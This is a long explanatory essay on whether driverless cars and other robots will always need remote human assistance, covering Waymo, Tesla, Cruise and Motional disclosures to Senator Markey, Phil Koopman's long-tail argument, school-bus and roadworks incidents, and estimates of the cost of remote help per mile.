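# Will rare situations always require remote human help for robots?

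## What remote assistance is and what "permanent" could mean

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a robot, while the robot controls its own movement. Driverless taxis use it every day. When a car's software cannot confidently interpret a street scene, the car sends a question over a data link, and a person at a desk, perhaps on another continent, looks at the camera images and replies. Some delivery and household robots also get help from people at a distance. It is an open question whether robots will always need some of this help, and people who disagree about it often mean different things by "always".

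The need for human help matters partly because the business case for a driverless vehicle rests largely on saved wages, and paying people to help reduces that saving. The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025) pointed out that the investment case for driverless lorries weakens when a company must pay someone to sit in each one. Moving that person to a desk helps only if they can serve many vehicles.

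Remote assistance also affects safety. In January 2024, a remote assistant told a car owned by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that a red light in San Francisco was green. The car entered the junction, and a moped rider with the right of way fell, with no reported injury. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Carnegie Mellon professor Phil Koopman cites the case as proof that bad remote advice can cause dangerous driving.

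Remote assistance also raises the question of whether companies are being honest when they call their robots "autonomous". Companies worry that the public will suspect people are secretly operating the robots, and sometimes the public does. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo confirmed that some of its remote assistants work overseas. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman complained that the company had dodged the obvious next question of whether those people are drivers.

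### One request, step by step

That same month Senator Ed Markey asked companies to describe their remote staff, and seven replied. Gerardo Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likened the staff of the lorry company Aurora to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers in Waymo's letter of 17 February. He wrote that a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's assistants don't watch any vehicle continuously and only deal with questions as they arrive.

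Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks with cones in an odd pattern. The automated driving system (the onboard software and hardware that drive the car) detects the cones but cannot determine which lane they close, so it requests remote assistance. According to McNamara, the system may also send a request as an extra check when it could proceed with confidence, so a request does not prove that the car is stuck.

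The request goes to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the scene. Some questions are trivial, such as whether the cabin is clean. For the cones, the assistant can mark a lane as closed or ask the car to use a particular lane. In the most complex scenes, the assistant proposes a whole path.

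While a request is open, the car stays in control. It keeps driving or waiting, using its own sensors, and most of the time it resolves the question before the assistant does. For example, a van blocking the lane may drive off, so the car no longer needs an answer. Many requests therefore never receive one, which makes them awkward to count. Waymo declined to give Markey its request rate and argued, partly for this reason, that the raw number is not very informative.

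When an assistant does answer, the answer takes seconds on average. Most of that time goes to reading the scene and responding, since the signal takes a median of only 150 milliseconds one way from Waymo's American centres and 250 from those abroad. The car then checks the advice against what it senses at that moment. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the road clears, the car reverses to make space, then rejoins the road at the assistant's suggestion. The assistant then returns to a shared pool. In February 2026 that pool had about 70 people on duty for 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If no advice helps, a roadside crew may have to retrieve the car by hand.

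Other companies arrange the steps differently, according to their replies to Markey. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops first, then sends its own plan for an assistant to approve or replace. May Mobility's assistants suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

All of these arrangements depend on the car requesting help, and a car that misreads a scene with full confidence sends no request. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, argues that many robotaxi incidents happened for this reason. One of his examples is freshly poured concrete, which cars from two companies have misread. More assistants would not have helped, because the cars did not detect that they needed one.

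### Advising, driving and watching

Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere directly controls the steering, braking or acceleration. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles, defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs part or all of the driving task in real time. Under the same rules, a remote assistant supplies information, advice or revised goals but does not drive.

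The two jobs place very different demands on the data link. A steering command that arrives half a second late applies to a spot the car has already left, while advice with the same delay is usually still good because the car compares it with the present scene before acting.

Tesla permits both remote advice and remote driving. Its assistants can give advice, change the car's path or nudge it a short way forwards or backwards. In a letter to Markey of 26 March 2026, Tesla's policy director Karen Steakley added that they may also take direct control, but only after exhausting every other option. They can take over only at 2 mph or less (another passage in the letter requires a standstill), and the system limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says direct control lets a remote driver move an awkwardly placed car at once, without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it.

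Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports three crashes under this kind of control between July 2025 and May 2026. The cars hit a metal fence, a construction barricade and a hidden tree stump at up to 9 mph. As Electrek remarked, every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but this is because the reports cover only crashes. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often these interventions end in a crash.

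Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

Someone who monitors must also notice trouble without a prompt. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman calls this person a supervisor. He contrasts the supervisor with a "decider", who waits for the machine to send a specific question, and an incident responder, who works out what to do next when a machine is stuck or has crashed. Companies blur these roles in practice. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitor the fleet but help with a car's decisions only when it sends a request.

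The distinction affects how long the human work will last. Watching a car continuously takes the same attention however well it drives. If one person supervises ten cars, better software doesn't reduce the labor per car until the company decides to trust that person with twenty. The work of answering questions shrinks without any such decision as the questions become less frequent.

Koopman doubts that the distinction between advising and driving will hold. Recognising the colour of a traffic light is part of a driver's work, and in San Francisco the remote assistant did that part. California's definition of the driving task gives him some support, because it includes recognising and classifying objects, and a remote driver need perform only part of the task. Waymo answers that its cars can reject advice and never rely on it alone, though the car at the red light did not reject the advice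 it received.

### Safe stops, operating domains and the long tail

A robot that cannot continue and gets no answer to its request for help needs to make a safe stop. Regulators call the resulting state a minimal risk condition, which California defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. Interiano said for Aurora that if no assistant responds, for whatever reason, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox gave Markey similar assurances about a lost connection.

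"Safe" in this sense refers to crashes, but a stationary car can do harm in other ways. After a mass shooting in Austin in early March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reported that a police officer, rather than a remote assistant, got the car out of the way by climbing in and driving it.

How often a robot has to stop depends a good deal on its operating domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and times in which its makers intend or regulators permit it to work. A robotaxi company might exclude snow and mountain roads, and the maker of a household robot might exclude stairs. A narrow domain keeps out many unusual situations, but never all. In Koopman's view, a robot should not get stuck inside its domain, so when one does get stuck, either something has forced it outside the domain or its designers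 have left a gap in the design.

Growth increases the need for remote help, because each new city has its own roads and habits. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (August 2026) reported that Waymo's cars, which were expanding to 15 American cities, kept encountering situations they weren't prepared to handle.

Many such situations belong to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Waymo gives the example of a car on a blocked, narrow street that has to use a private driveway, which it would normally avoid, to let a lorry past. According to Tesla's crash reports, one of its cars turned into a car park in Austin in September 2025 and hit a metal chain across the entrance. Another did the same in Dallas eight months later, so the fleet had evidently not learned from the first collision. Homes have a long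 tail too, which includes situations such as a cat asleep in the laundry basket or a visitor's crutches propped against a door.

A large fleet routinely encounters this kind of rare event. Most human drivers will never see an event that happens once in a million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, so it would encounter such an event about four times a week.

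### Three claims behind one word

"Permanent" remote help may mean only that someone can always be reached. Waymo promised this in 2024, when it wrote that a helpful human is "no more than a touch of a button away". Help can be permanent in this sense whatever the workload. One person on call for an entire country would be enough, even if they had received no calls for a month.

A stronger claim is that the number of assistants per vehicle never approaches zero. That number depends on how many requests each vehicle sends and how long an assistant spends on each one, plus some spare capacity for busy hours. The total number of assistants can rise even as the number per vehicle falls. If a fleet grows tenfold while the help each vehicle needs falls to a fifth, the company needs about twice as many assistants. News that a robotaxi company is hiring remote staff is therefore weak evidence about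 whether the number per vehicle is falling.

The remaining claim is that the machine operates safely only because a person answers. A vehicle may be safe when nobody replies but still get into danger by acting on a wrong answer, as in the San Francisco red light case. Aurora's rule that silence from an assistant should not affect the lorry's safety deals with missing answers.

Koopman argues that a person whose answer can change what the car does has a part in safety, and that asking is a waste of time if the answer can't change anything. Waymo can respond that its cars sometimes ask only to double-check a decision. But a check that can improve a decision can also make it worse, so Koopman's argument seems to hold, at least for requests that affect how the car moves.

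People can accept some of these claims and deny others. Waymo accepts that a person will stay within reach, expects requests per mile to keep falling, and denies that safety depends on the person's reply. Koopman believes that safety does depend partly on remote staff, but that their hours can fall enough for companies to make a profit. Someone could also consistently believe that cars will always stop safely by themselves but will strand passengers so often that call centres will always need staff. A legislator with no opinion about software might want a person to be reachable just so that the police have someone to talk to.

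Koopman predicts that people will remain part of the work this decade and probably the next, barring a major innovation. This is a much weaker claim than saying they will always remain part of it.

There are three main views in this debate. The first is that new kinds of situations will never run out, so robots will keep needing people to resolve them. The second, more optimistic view is that requests for help will fall so fast that answering them will cost almost nothing, even if a few always remain. The third is that a person must be reachable however good the robot becomes, because somebody has to answer to passengers, police and courts when it does harm.

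## The view that new situations never run out

Koopman has made the fullest argument that cars will always meet something new. The argument depends on the meaning of "edge case". Engineers generally use the term for a rare or unusual situation, but Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* uses it for anything missing or under-represented in the data used to train a car's software, however common it is on the street.

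By this definition, a person in a high-visibility vest is an edge case for a car whose makers avoided roadworks when gathering data. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

Bad luck in sampling leaves other gaps. Koopman compares training data to the results of a million lottery tickets. About one ticket in 292 million wins the grand prize in America's Powerball, so the sample almost certainly won't contain the result that matters most. Severe crashes are similarly rare and important.

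The hardest gaps to find involve only familiar things. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. Any decent set of training data includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is just resting a hand on it, a car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The scenes look nearly alike, and the clues that separate them are unreliable, since the worker may have no bright vest and the roadworks may be round a corner. School crossings pose a similar problem, because a stop paddle tells drivers to stay stopped only when someone is holding it out, not when it hangs at their side.

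A Waymo car met a combination of this kind shortly before California barred the company from freeways in November 2026. Police were running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the car tried to overtake the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Police cars, slow traffic and an empty shoulder are all familiar, but together they meant that the car should stay behind.

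### Why more driving may not find them

Koopman made the numerical part of his case in a 2018 paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. His summary of it, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), criticises what he calls drive/fail/fix, in which engineers test cars on the road until something goes wrong, fix it and repeat. This works well when there are few kinds of failure. But it may never make a car safe enough if surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare kinds of event together make up so much of the total probability that more driving uncovers new kinds only slowly.

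In slides for a NASA workshop that October, Koopman (2018) gave the example of a car that meets a dangerous surprise once in every million miles. Its engineers test it for a billion miles and fix whatever they find. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the engineers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the car still meets about a thousand surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, so the engineers see only 1% of all kinds. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

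At the start of the test, nobody could tell which of these worlds the car was in, because surprises are equally frequent in both. The difference shows up only in how often earlier surprises repeat. Driving a billion miles would take nearly five years at four million miles a week, a rate Waymo's robotaxi fleet had passed by February 2026.

Real roads must lie somewhere between the two, with some surprises turning up every month and others once in decades. The mixture determines how fast the novelty rate (the chance, per mile, of meeting a kind of situation never encountered before) can fall. Koopman has never claimed to know the mixture. His 2018 slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and in 2026 he still wrote only that the tail "might be" too heavy for companies to catch enough of the surprises in it.

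The whole argument, with the later conclusion about remote staff, goes roughly like this:

1. A car that learned to drive from data is reliable only in situations that the data represented well.
2. Rare kinds of situation are so numerous that no practical amount of driving will reveal most of them, yet together they are common enough to matter. (This is the empirical premise.)
3. The world keeps changing, which adds new kinds.
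4. A car in a situation that its training did not cover lacks the common sense to work out what to do, while a person usually has it.
5. So cars on open roads will keep needing people to help them.

A company could test the premise about numbers by sorting its cars' difficulties by kind and counting how many kinds were new in each successive million miles. If the count fell towards zero, the premise would be wrong. Waymo has published no such count, and it declined to tell Senator Markey even how often its cars request remote help, so outsiders mostly have to argue from the incidents that reach the news.

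Hardly anyone disputes that the world changes. Shared electric scooters, for example, were almost unknown on city streets before 2017. The claims about learning and common sense are more open to dispute because they describe machines of a certain type, and better machines could make them false even if the roads stayed just as unpredictable.

Even some developers accept much of this view. Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, writes in its blog post *Diagnosing the Long Tail* that machines on the road face "effectively infinite variation". It responds by diagnosing what its system gets wrong and training it on those weaknesses. That only helps if training on one situation also improves how the system handles others, since nobody can train a car on infinitely many situations one at a time.

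Koopman holds that, equipment faults aside, any mistake a car makes is by definition an edge case. If so, the claim that edge cases will never run out means only that cars will never stop making mistakes. Human drivers never stop making mistakes either, and they manage without a remote assistant. To show that cars will always need remote help, Koopman would have to show that there will always be situations in which the car can detect that it is in difficulty and a person can get it out. Many edge cases don't meet those conditions, because sometimes the car doesn't detect its mistake and so sends no request, or it handles an unfamiliar scene without help.

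Koopman calls edge cases "here to stay," but his forecast about remote staff shows that he does not claim the same about human helpers. He thinks companies are easily a decade away from catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, if they can do it at all. His view therefore allows for a future in which new situations keep arising and cars handle them without remote help.

### What the industry expected in 2022

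Several people in the business had reached the same conclusion years earlier. In September 2022, Reuters asked executives and engineers whether remote supervisors would ever go away, in a report that Carrier Management republished. Kyle Vogt, then head of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, answered, "Why?" He liked being able to tell customers that a human was always there.

Koosha Kaveh, whose company Imperium Drive had people operating cars remotely in the English city of Milton Keynes, was more definite. He said there would be no fully autonomous vehicles even decades later. But he expected fewer edge cases as self-driving cars, which are more predictable than people, filled the roads. So he thought change could make driving easier as well as harder, which Koopman's premise about a changing world leaves out.

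These forecasts are weak evidence, partly because Kaveh's business depended on remote operators. Vogt's reason had little to do with novelty, since a passenger may want someone there even if the car never needs them. Vogt said Cruise's cars relied on people less than 1% of the time at that point. Reuters pointed out that in a large fleet, this would still leave many cars stopped in the road waiting for an answer.

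James Routh, the head of the vehicle-testing company AB Dynamics, told Reuters that cars could meet "tens of billions of potential edge cases". Sarah Larner of Wejo, a car-data company, said such numbers come from taking one edge case and adding variants such as the weather. Thirty-four yes-or-no details, such as whether the road is wet or whether it is dark, produce about 17 billion combinations.

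A driver who understands rain and knows what a ball rolling into the road may mean doesn't need a separate lesson about balls in the rain. A combination is a new thing to learn only if it changes the right response, as it does when the person beside a stop sign is holding it up. Koopman's argument depends on how many combinations do that, which Routh did not estimate. The number must be far smaller than tens of billions, though it could still be too large for any company to work through.

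### School buses in Austin

A robot may keep mishandling a situation even after the problem is known. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district in Austin, Texas, that tried to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. American law forbids drivers to pass a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had been passing such buses since the first week of the school year in August 2025, sometimes after slowing or stopping.

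Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that cameras had since recorded five more violations, including one in which a student was still in the road. The lawyer's letter is in the investigation file of NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo had completed its update on 17 November and believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

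In early December the district offered Waymo its buses for testing. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, described the session in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo brought two cars to a district car park, where Hafezizadeh supplied seven buses from different manufacturers and his staff spent four hours doing whatever Waymo asked. He said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations for the school year.

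The violations soon after the session prove little about the training. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates them to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Waymo may not have put the new data into its cars by then, and in January it was still reviewing what it had learned. Four hours in a car park is also a small sample, and the session lacked the oncoming traffic and wandering children of a real stop. A case on 25 March is better evidence about the training, because it came more than three months after the session and four after the update. The radio station Talk1370 reported it in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

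In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. But the period after the fix was longer than the part of the school year before it, so the count alone can't show that the cars didn't improve. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says the cars have improved a great deal and have received no citations since March. Some of those months were summer holidays, but the problem still looks slow to fix rather than impossible to fix.

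Travis Pickford, an Austin police official, compared Waymo with human drivers, telling FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received one citation for passing a school bus that autumn did not get a second. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because its fleet drives past many more stopped school buses in a term than one person does. But a fleet is supposed to have an advantage, since all of its cars can receive the same correction at once. In Austin, the correction reached the whole fleet in November, and the violations continued.

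Koopman speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large network turns camera images into driving decisions without separate stages that engineers can inspect. He thinks this approach produces sophisticated driving with less work at the start, but if the network learns an unwanted behavior, engineers may struggle to find the training examples that will remove it.

Roadworks have followed a similar course. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Rivers counts another 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none causing a collision or injury. California then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. Officials said the incursions had recurred despite corrective action, according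 to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo took its cars off freeways across the country while it worked on a lasting fix. Shrinking the operating domain this way deals with a troublesome situation without remote help, but passengers lose the service.

The school bus and roadworks cases support the claim that a company can know about a problem for months without fixing it. For remote staff, this may matter just as much as the premise that rare kinds of situation are too numerous to find. The cases do not support that premise, because neither school buses nor roadworks are new situations. A fleet could stop meeting new situations and still need help in many familiar ones.

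### Common sense, human and artificial

Human drivers also meet new situations. Few driving lessons cover a loose horse on a motorway, yet most drivers who meet one get past it without remote help. If human drivers don't need remote assistants to handle new situations, it is not obvious why driverless cars should.

Koopman replies that people handle new situations with common sense. They know enough about how the world works to reason beyond their own experience. They can also sense that something is wrong before they know what it is, and slow down while they work it out. He once saw a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it, and might have driven between them. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see. If he had kept going, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog away,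 and perhaps its owner. He writes that machine learning has no common sense and is at best uneven at faking it.

Common sense doesn't make people reliable in familiar situations. Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the federal accident investigators' preliminary account, a Waymo car passed a bus there on 12 January 2026 after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the signals were off. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during the incident, though their drivers faced a situation that was easy to understand. Koopman's reply is about strange scenes that are hard to understand, and he is probably right that people handle those well.

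His flat denial that machines have common sense has held up less well. The general-purpose AI models of 2026 can identify what is odd in a picture of an unfamiliar street and suggest a careful response. Given a picture of a dog on its hind legs in the road and a person at the kerb, a good model has a fair chance of inferring that there is a leash. The text used to train such models also describes many of the local customs that Koopman lists as problems for a car. Two that a remote assistant on another continent may never have heard of are the Pittsburgh parking chair, which residents leave in the street to reserve a space, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of the oncoming traffic as the light goes green.

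Koopman writes that foundation models, large models trained on very broad data, may help cars handle more rare situations but will not by themselves make cars acceptably safe any time soon. He also expects artificially generated training scenes to help but not to be enough. In these remarks he does not discuss a more direct use, giving the model the remote assistant's job. The car would send its question to the model first, and a person would see only the questions the model could not answer. The model could take a few seconds to respond, since human assistants take seconds too.

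Koopman's point about cars that confidently misread a scene, and so never request help, is a stronger objection to this than the one about common sense. In the story of the dog, nobody prompted him to look for a leash. He sensed that something was odd before he reasoned about it. A model that only answers a car's questions would never have received one about the leash. A company could instead have the model watch the road all the time, but it would then have to react in time at driving speed and would raise false alarms of its own.

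Overconfidence can affect the model's answers too. Suppose it judges 99 out of 100 unfamiliar scenes correctly. If it is unsure about the other one, it passes that scene to a person, who handles one scene instead of 100. If it is confident about all 100, it answers them all itself, and people have no work to do even though one car needed help and acts on a mistake.

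## The view that the cost of help shrinks to almost nothing

Robotaxi companies mostly accept that their cars will keep encountering strange situations. But they argue that a person can deal with most of these in seconds and that the cars request help less and less often, so the cost will become trivial even if it never reaches zero.

In his letter to Markey, McNamara wrote on Waymo's behalf that requests for help do not rise in proportion to miles driven, because better software has "materially reduced" the number per mile. He expects this to continue and staffing to change with it. He also wrote that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant replies, as Waymo had said in May 2024, but he did not indicate whether that share is growing.

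The rate of requests might fall because each time an assistant approves or corrects a car's plan, the company gets an example of the right answer that it can use to train the whole fleet. Motional told Markey that it uses its assistants' work in this way. Some fixes also remove a whole class of questions. In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may go. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a surge in these questions, Waymo added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there now have more context and send fewer requests.

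Motional supplied the only figures on how the work has changed. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car get round an unusual stationary obstacle, and by March 2026 about 6% did. The total could have fallen by nearly nine-tenths while other kinds of interaction stayed as common as before, or it could have stayed the same while the other kinds became more than nine times as common. Motional didn't say in its letter which is closer to the truth. Senator Markey's office had asked all seven companies how often people intervene, and none gave a rate, so the claim that the rate is falling rests largely on the companies' word.

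### Cruise and the question "Why?"

When Kyle Vogt of Cruise answered "Why?" in 2022, he accepted that remote staff would stay and denied that this was a problem. His answer fits this view better than the belief that robots will always meet new situations. Scott (2022), in *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says*, found it surprising because most companies had said software would gradually replace such staff.

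Remote assistants can't have accounted for much of Cruise's losses. Scott noted that the company was losing $5 million a day, which it blamed partly on labour costs. But Cruise had begun its paid driverless service that June with about 30 cars. Even one assistant per car, day and night, at $30 an hour would have cost about $22,000 a day, less than half of 1% of the loss.

More figures came out after October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street and California suspended the company's driverless permits. The New York Times then reported that staff had been intervening every few miles. Cruise told CNBC that its cars had a remote session about every four or five miles and that it kept roughly one assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 cars. Vogt wrote in an online forum that the cars were getting help 2% to 4% of the time, which he thought was already so low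 that reducing it further would save little money.

These numbers are consistent, since twenty cars that each need help 3% of the time would keep one assistant busy for 60% of a shift. But 3% is higher than the "less than 1%" that Vogt had given Reuters in 2022. He may have measured it differently, or the cars may have moved on to harder streets. Either way, Cruise's public figures did not show a falling need for help. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before anyone could learn whether Vogt was right about the cost of help.

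### What Waymo's staffing implies

Waymo's figures for February 2026 are a better test: about 70 assistants were on duty for 3,000 vehicles driving four million miles a week. The number of assistants is a more useful clue to the cost of help than to how often the cars need it, although Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* presented it as an important clue to frequency.

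With 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles, each assistant covers about 43. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, or 340 miles for each hour an assistant is on duty. If an assistant costs $30 an hour, remote assistance costs about 9 cents a mile. A taxi driver paid the same hourly rate and averaging 15 miles an hour would cost $2 a mile, more than 20 times as much.

The $30 hourly cost is an assumption. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where wages are much lower, but supervisors, offices and retraining every six months raise the cost. At $15 an hour, help would cost just over 4 cents a mile, and at $60 about 18 cents.

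Robotaxis drive some of their miles empty, and fares have to cover those miles too. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California between July and September had no rider aboard. If that share held for the whole fleet, remote assistance at 9 cents per mile driven would cost about 17 cents for each mile with a passenger. Waymo gave 400,000 rides a week in February, so remote assistance cost about 88 cents a ride with empty miles included, or a little over 4% of a $20 fare.

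If requests fell tenfold and Waymo cut its staff in proportion, it would have seven people on duty for 3,000 vehicles. The cost would drop below 1 cent a mile, and the company would save about $16.5 million a year. A second tenfold fall would save only another $1.7 million or so, roughly the pay of a handful of engineers. As remote help gets cheaper, a company has less reason to eliminate the last of it, so it could remain in use because it costs so little. This gives Vogt's "Why?" a financial basis.

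In practice, staffing probably couldn't fall that far. Waymo runs four centres so that one can take over from another, and it certifies assistants separately for different kinds of request. Seven people would leave an average of fewer than two at each centre. But a larger fleet would spread the minimum staff over more miles, so this is a bigger problem for small operators.

Waymo's fleet has grown by half since then. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported a May recall of 3,791 vehicles, and the two recalls Rivers reported in November covered 4,488. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staffing figure. If it still had 70 people on duty, each would serve about 64 vehicles. If each person still served 43 vehicles, Waymo would need about 105 people, and the cost per vehicle would not have fallen since February.

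Comparisons between companies can mislead because companies may count their vehicles differently. A newsletter that Human Progress reposted concludes that Waymo is far ahead of the Chinese company Pony.ai, because Waymo has 43 vehicles per assistant and Pony.ai had 20 in early 2025, when it was aiming for 30 by the end of that year. But Waymo's figure includes every car in the fleet, even those parked or charging. If its moving cars average 15 miles an hour, only about 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. Unless Pony.ai also counted its idle cars, most of the gap may come from this difference in counting.

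### What the staff may be doing

The number of assistants on duty is a poor guide to how often cars ask for help, because the same 70 assistants could handle very different rates of requests. If they spend half their time answering requests and each takes 20 seconds, every assistant gives 90 answers an hour, or one for about every 4 miles driven. If they spend a tenth of their time answering and each request takes a minute, every assistant gives six answers an hour, or one for about every 57 miles.

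They also do work that has little to do with driving. Waymo's count of 70 includes its Event Response Team, the senior staff who handle collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. Other tasks are as small as glancing at a camera image to see whether a cabin is clean or someone is still inside.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how much time some of this takes. According to Hubbard, remote staff helped stopped Waymo cars in California 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. These are probably the stops that CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires companies to count, in which, for at least 30 seconds, a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo also reported 201 collisions in the state that quarter,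 or six per million miles, counting even the slightest contact.

The table applies those rates to the four million miles a week that the whole fleet drove in February, when 70 people on duty supplied about 11,800 hours of work a week. The times per task are guesses, and the first row assumes that a person checks the cabin after every ride, which Waymo has not said.

| Task | Times a week | Assumed time for each | Share of staff hours |
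|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a cabin after a ride | 400,000 | 10 seconds | 9% |
| Helping a stopped car | 20,000 | 1 minute | 3% |
| Responding to a collision | 24 | 3 hours | 0.6% |

Together these tasks take up only about an eighth of the hours. Even if the guesses are two or three times too low, assistants spend most of their time on something else. They may be answering many short questions from cars that never stop for long, or they may spend much of their shift waiting.

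This difference affects the forecast. If assistants are busy answering requests, every request that better software prevents saves some labour. If they are mostly waiting, Waymo has staffed for the busiest hours, and fewer requests at quiet times will save no labour. McNamara says Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough people, which suggests that busy hours influence staffing a good deal.

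Growth can reduce the cost per car of keeping staff on standby, even if the cars don't improve. When requests arrive independently, a shared pool needs spare staff roughly in proportion to the square root of its workload. A fleet that keeps 25 assistants busy might need another 10 in reserve, while one that keeps 100 busy might need another 20. Four times the work then takes about 3.4 times the staff. The rule fails when a single event causes many cars to need help at once.

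### The other people a robotaxi needs

Remote assistants are a small part of the workforce behind a robotaxi. Keeping 70 of them on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time jobs. Waymo told Markey that it was creating thousands of American jobs for people such as mechanics, professional test drivers, and depot staff who prepare cars for passengers. The claim is plausible, though Waymo had an obvious reason to stress American jobs to a senator who was asking about staff overseas. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker about what passengers leave on the back seat, which apparently includes human faeces and worse.

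Seventy people on duty for 3,000 vehicles works out at 34 minutes of an assistant's time per vehicle per day. Cleaning, charging and inspecting a car could easily take that long. The amount of this work depends on how many people ride and how far the cars go, and a car will still need cleaning after a passenger is sick, however good its driving software becomes. Depot labour will therefore probably shrink more slowly than remote assistance, and a company that no longer needed any remote assistants could still employ most of its current staff.

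Waymo might also lose money by dismissing its remote assistants, because they save other workers a journey. It spends 9 cents a mile on remote staff and has one assisted stop about every 200 miles, which comes to roughly $18 a stop even if none of that money is assigned to the staff's other work. At the same hourly rate, two people who spend an hour fetching a stranded car cost $60. If one stop in three needed a crew because there was no remote help, dismissing the assistants would cost more than it saved. Waymo noted in its January filing that some cars might have got moving without the help they received, so the share of stops that would need a crew is unknown. But the company would also have to count blocked streets and passengers who don't come back.

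This is a good argument for keeping some form of remote help. It doesn't show that a person has to provide it.

### Letting an AI model answer first

A large AI model, running in a data centre because it is too big for the car, could answer the cars' questions before any person saw them. The company would have to decide which answers to trust. It could have the model estimate how likely each answer was to be right, and send only those above a set level of confidence straight to the car.

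Waymo would be well placed to try this because it records every exchange between its cars and its assistants. It could give the model thousands of old requests, compare its answers with the ones people gave at the time, and set the required level of confidence before the model advised any cars. The human answers would be an imperfect standard, however, because they would include the one from the assistant in San Francisco who mistook a red light for green.

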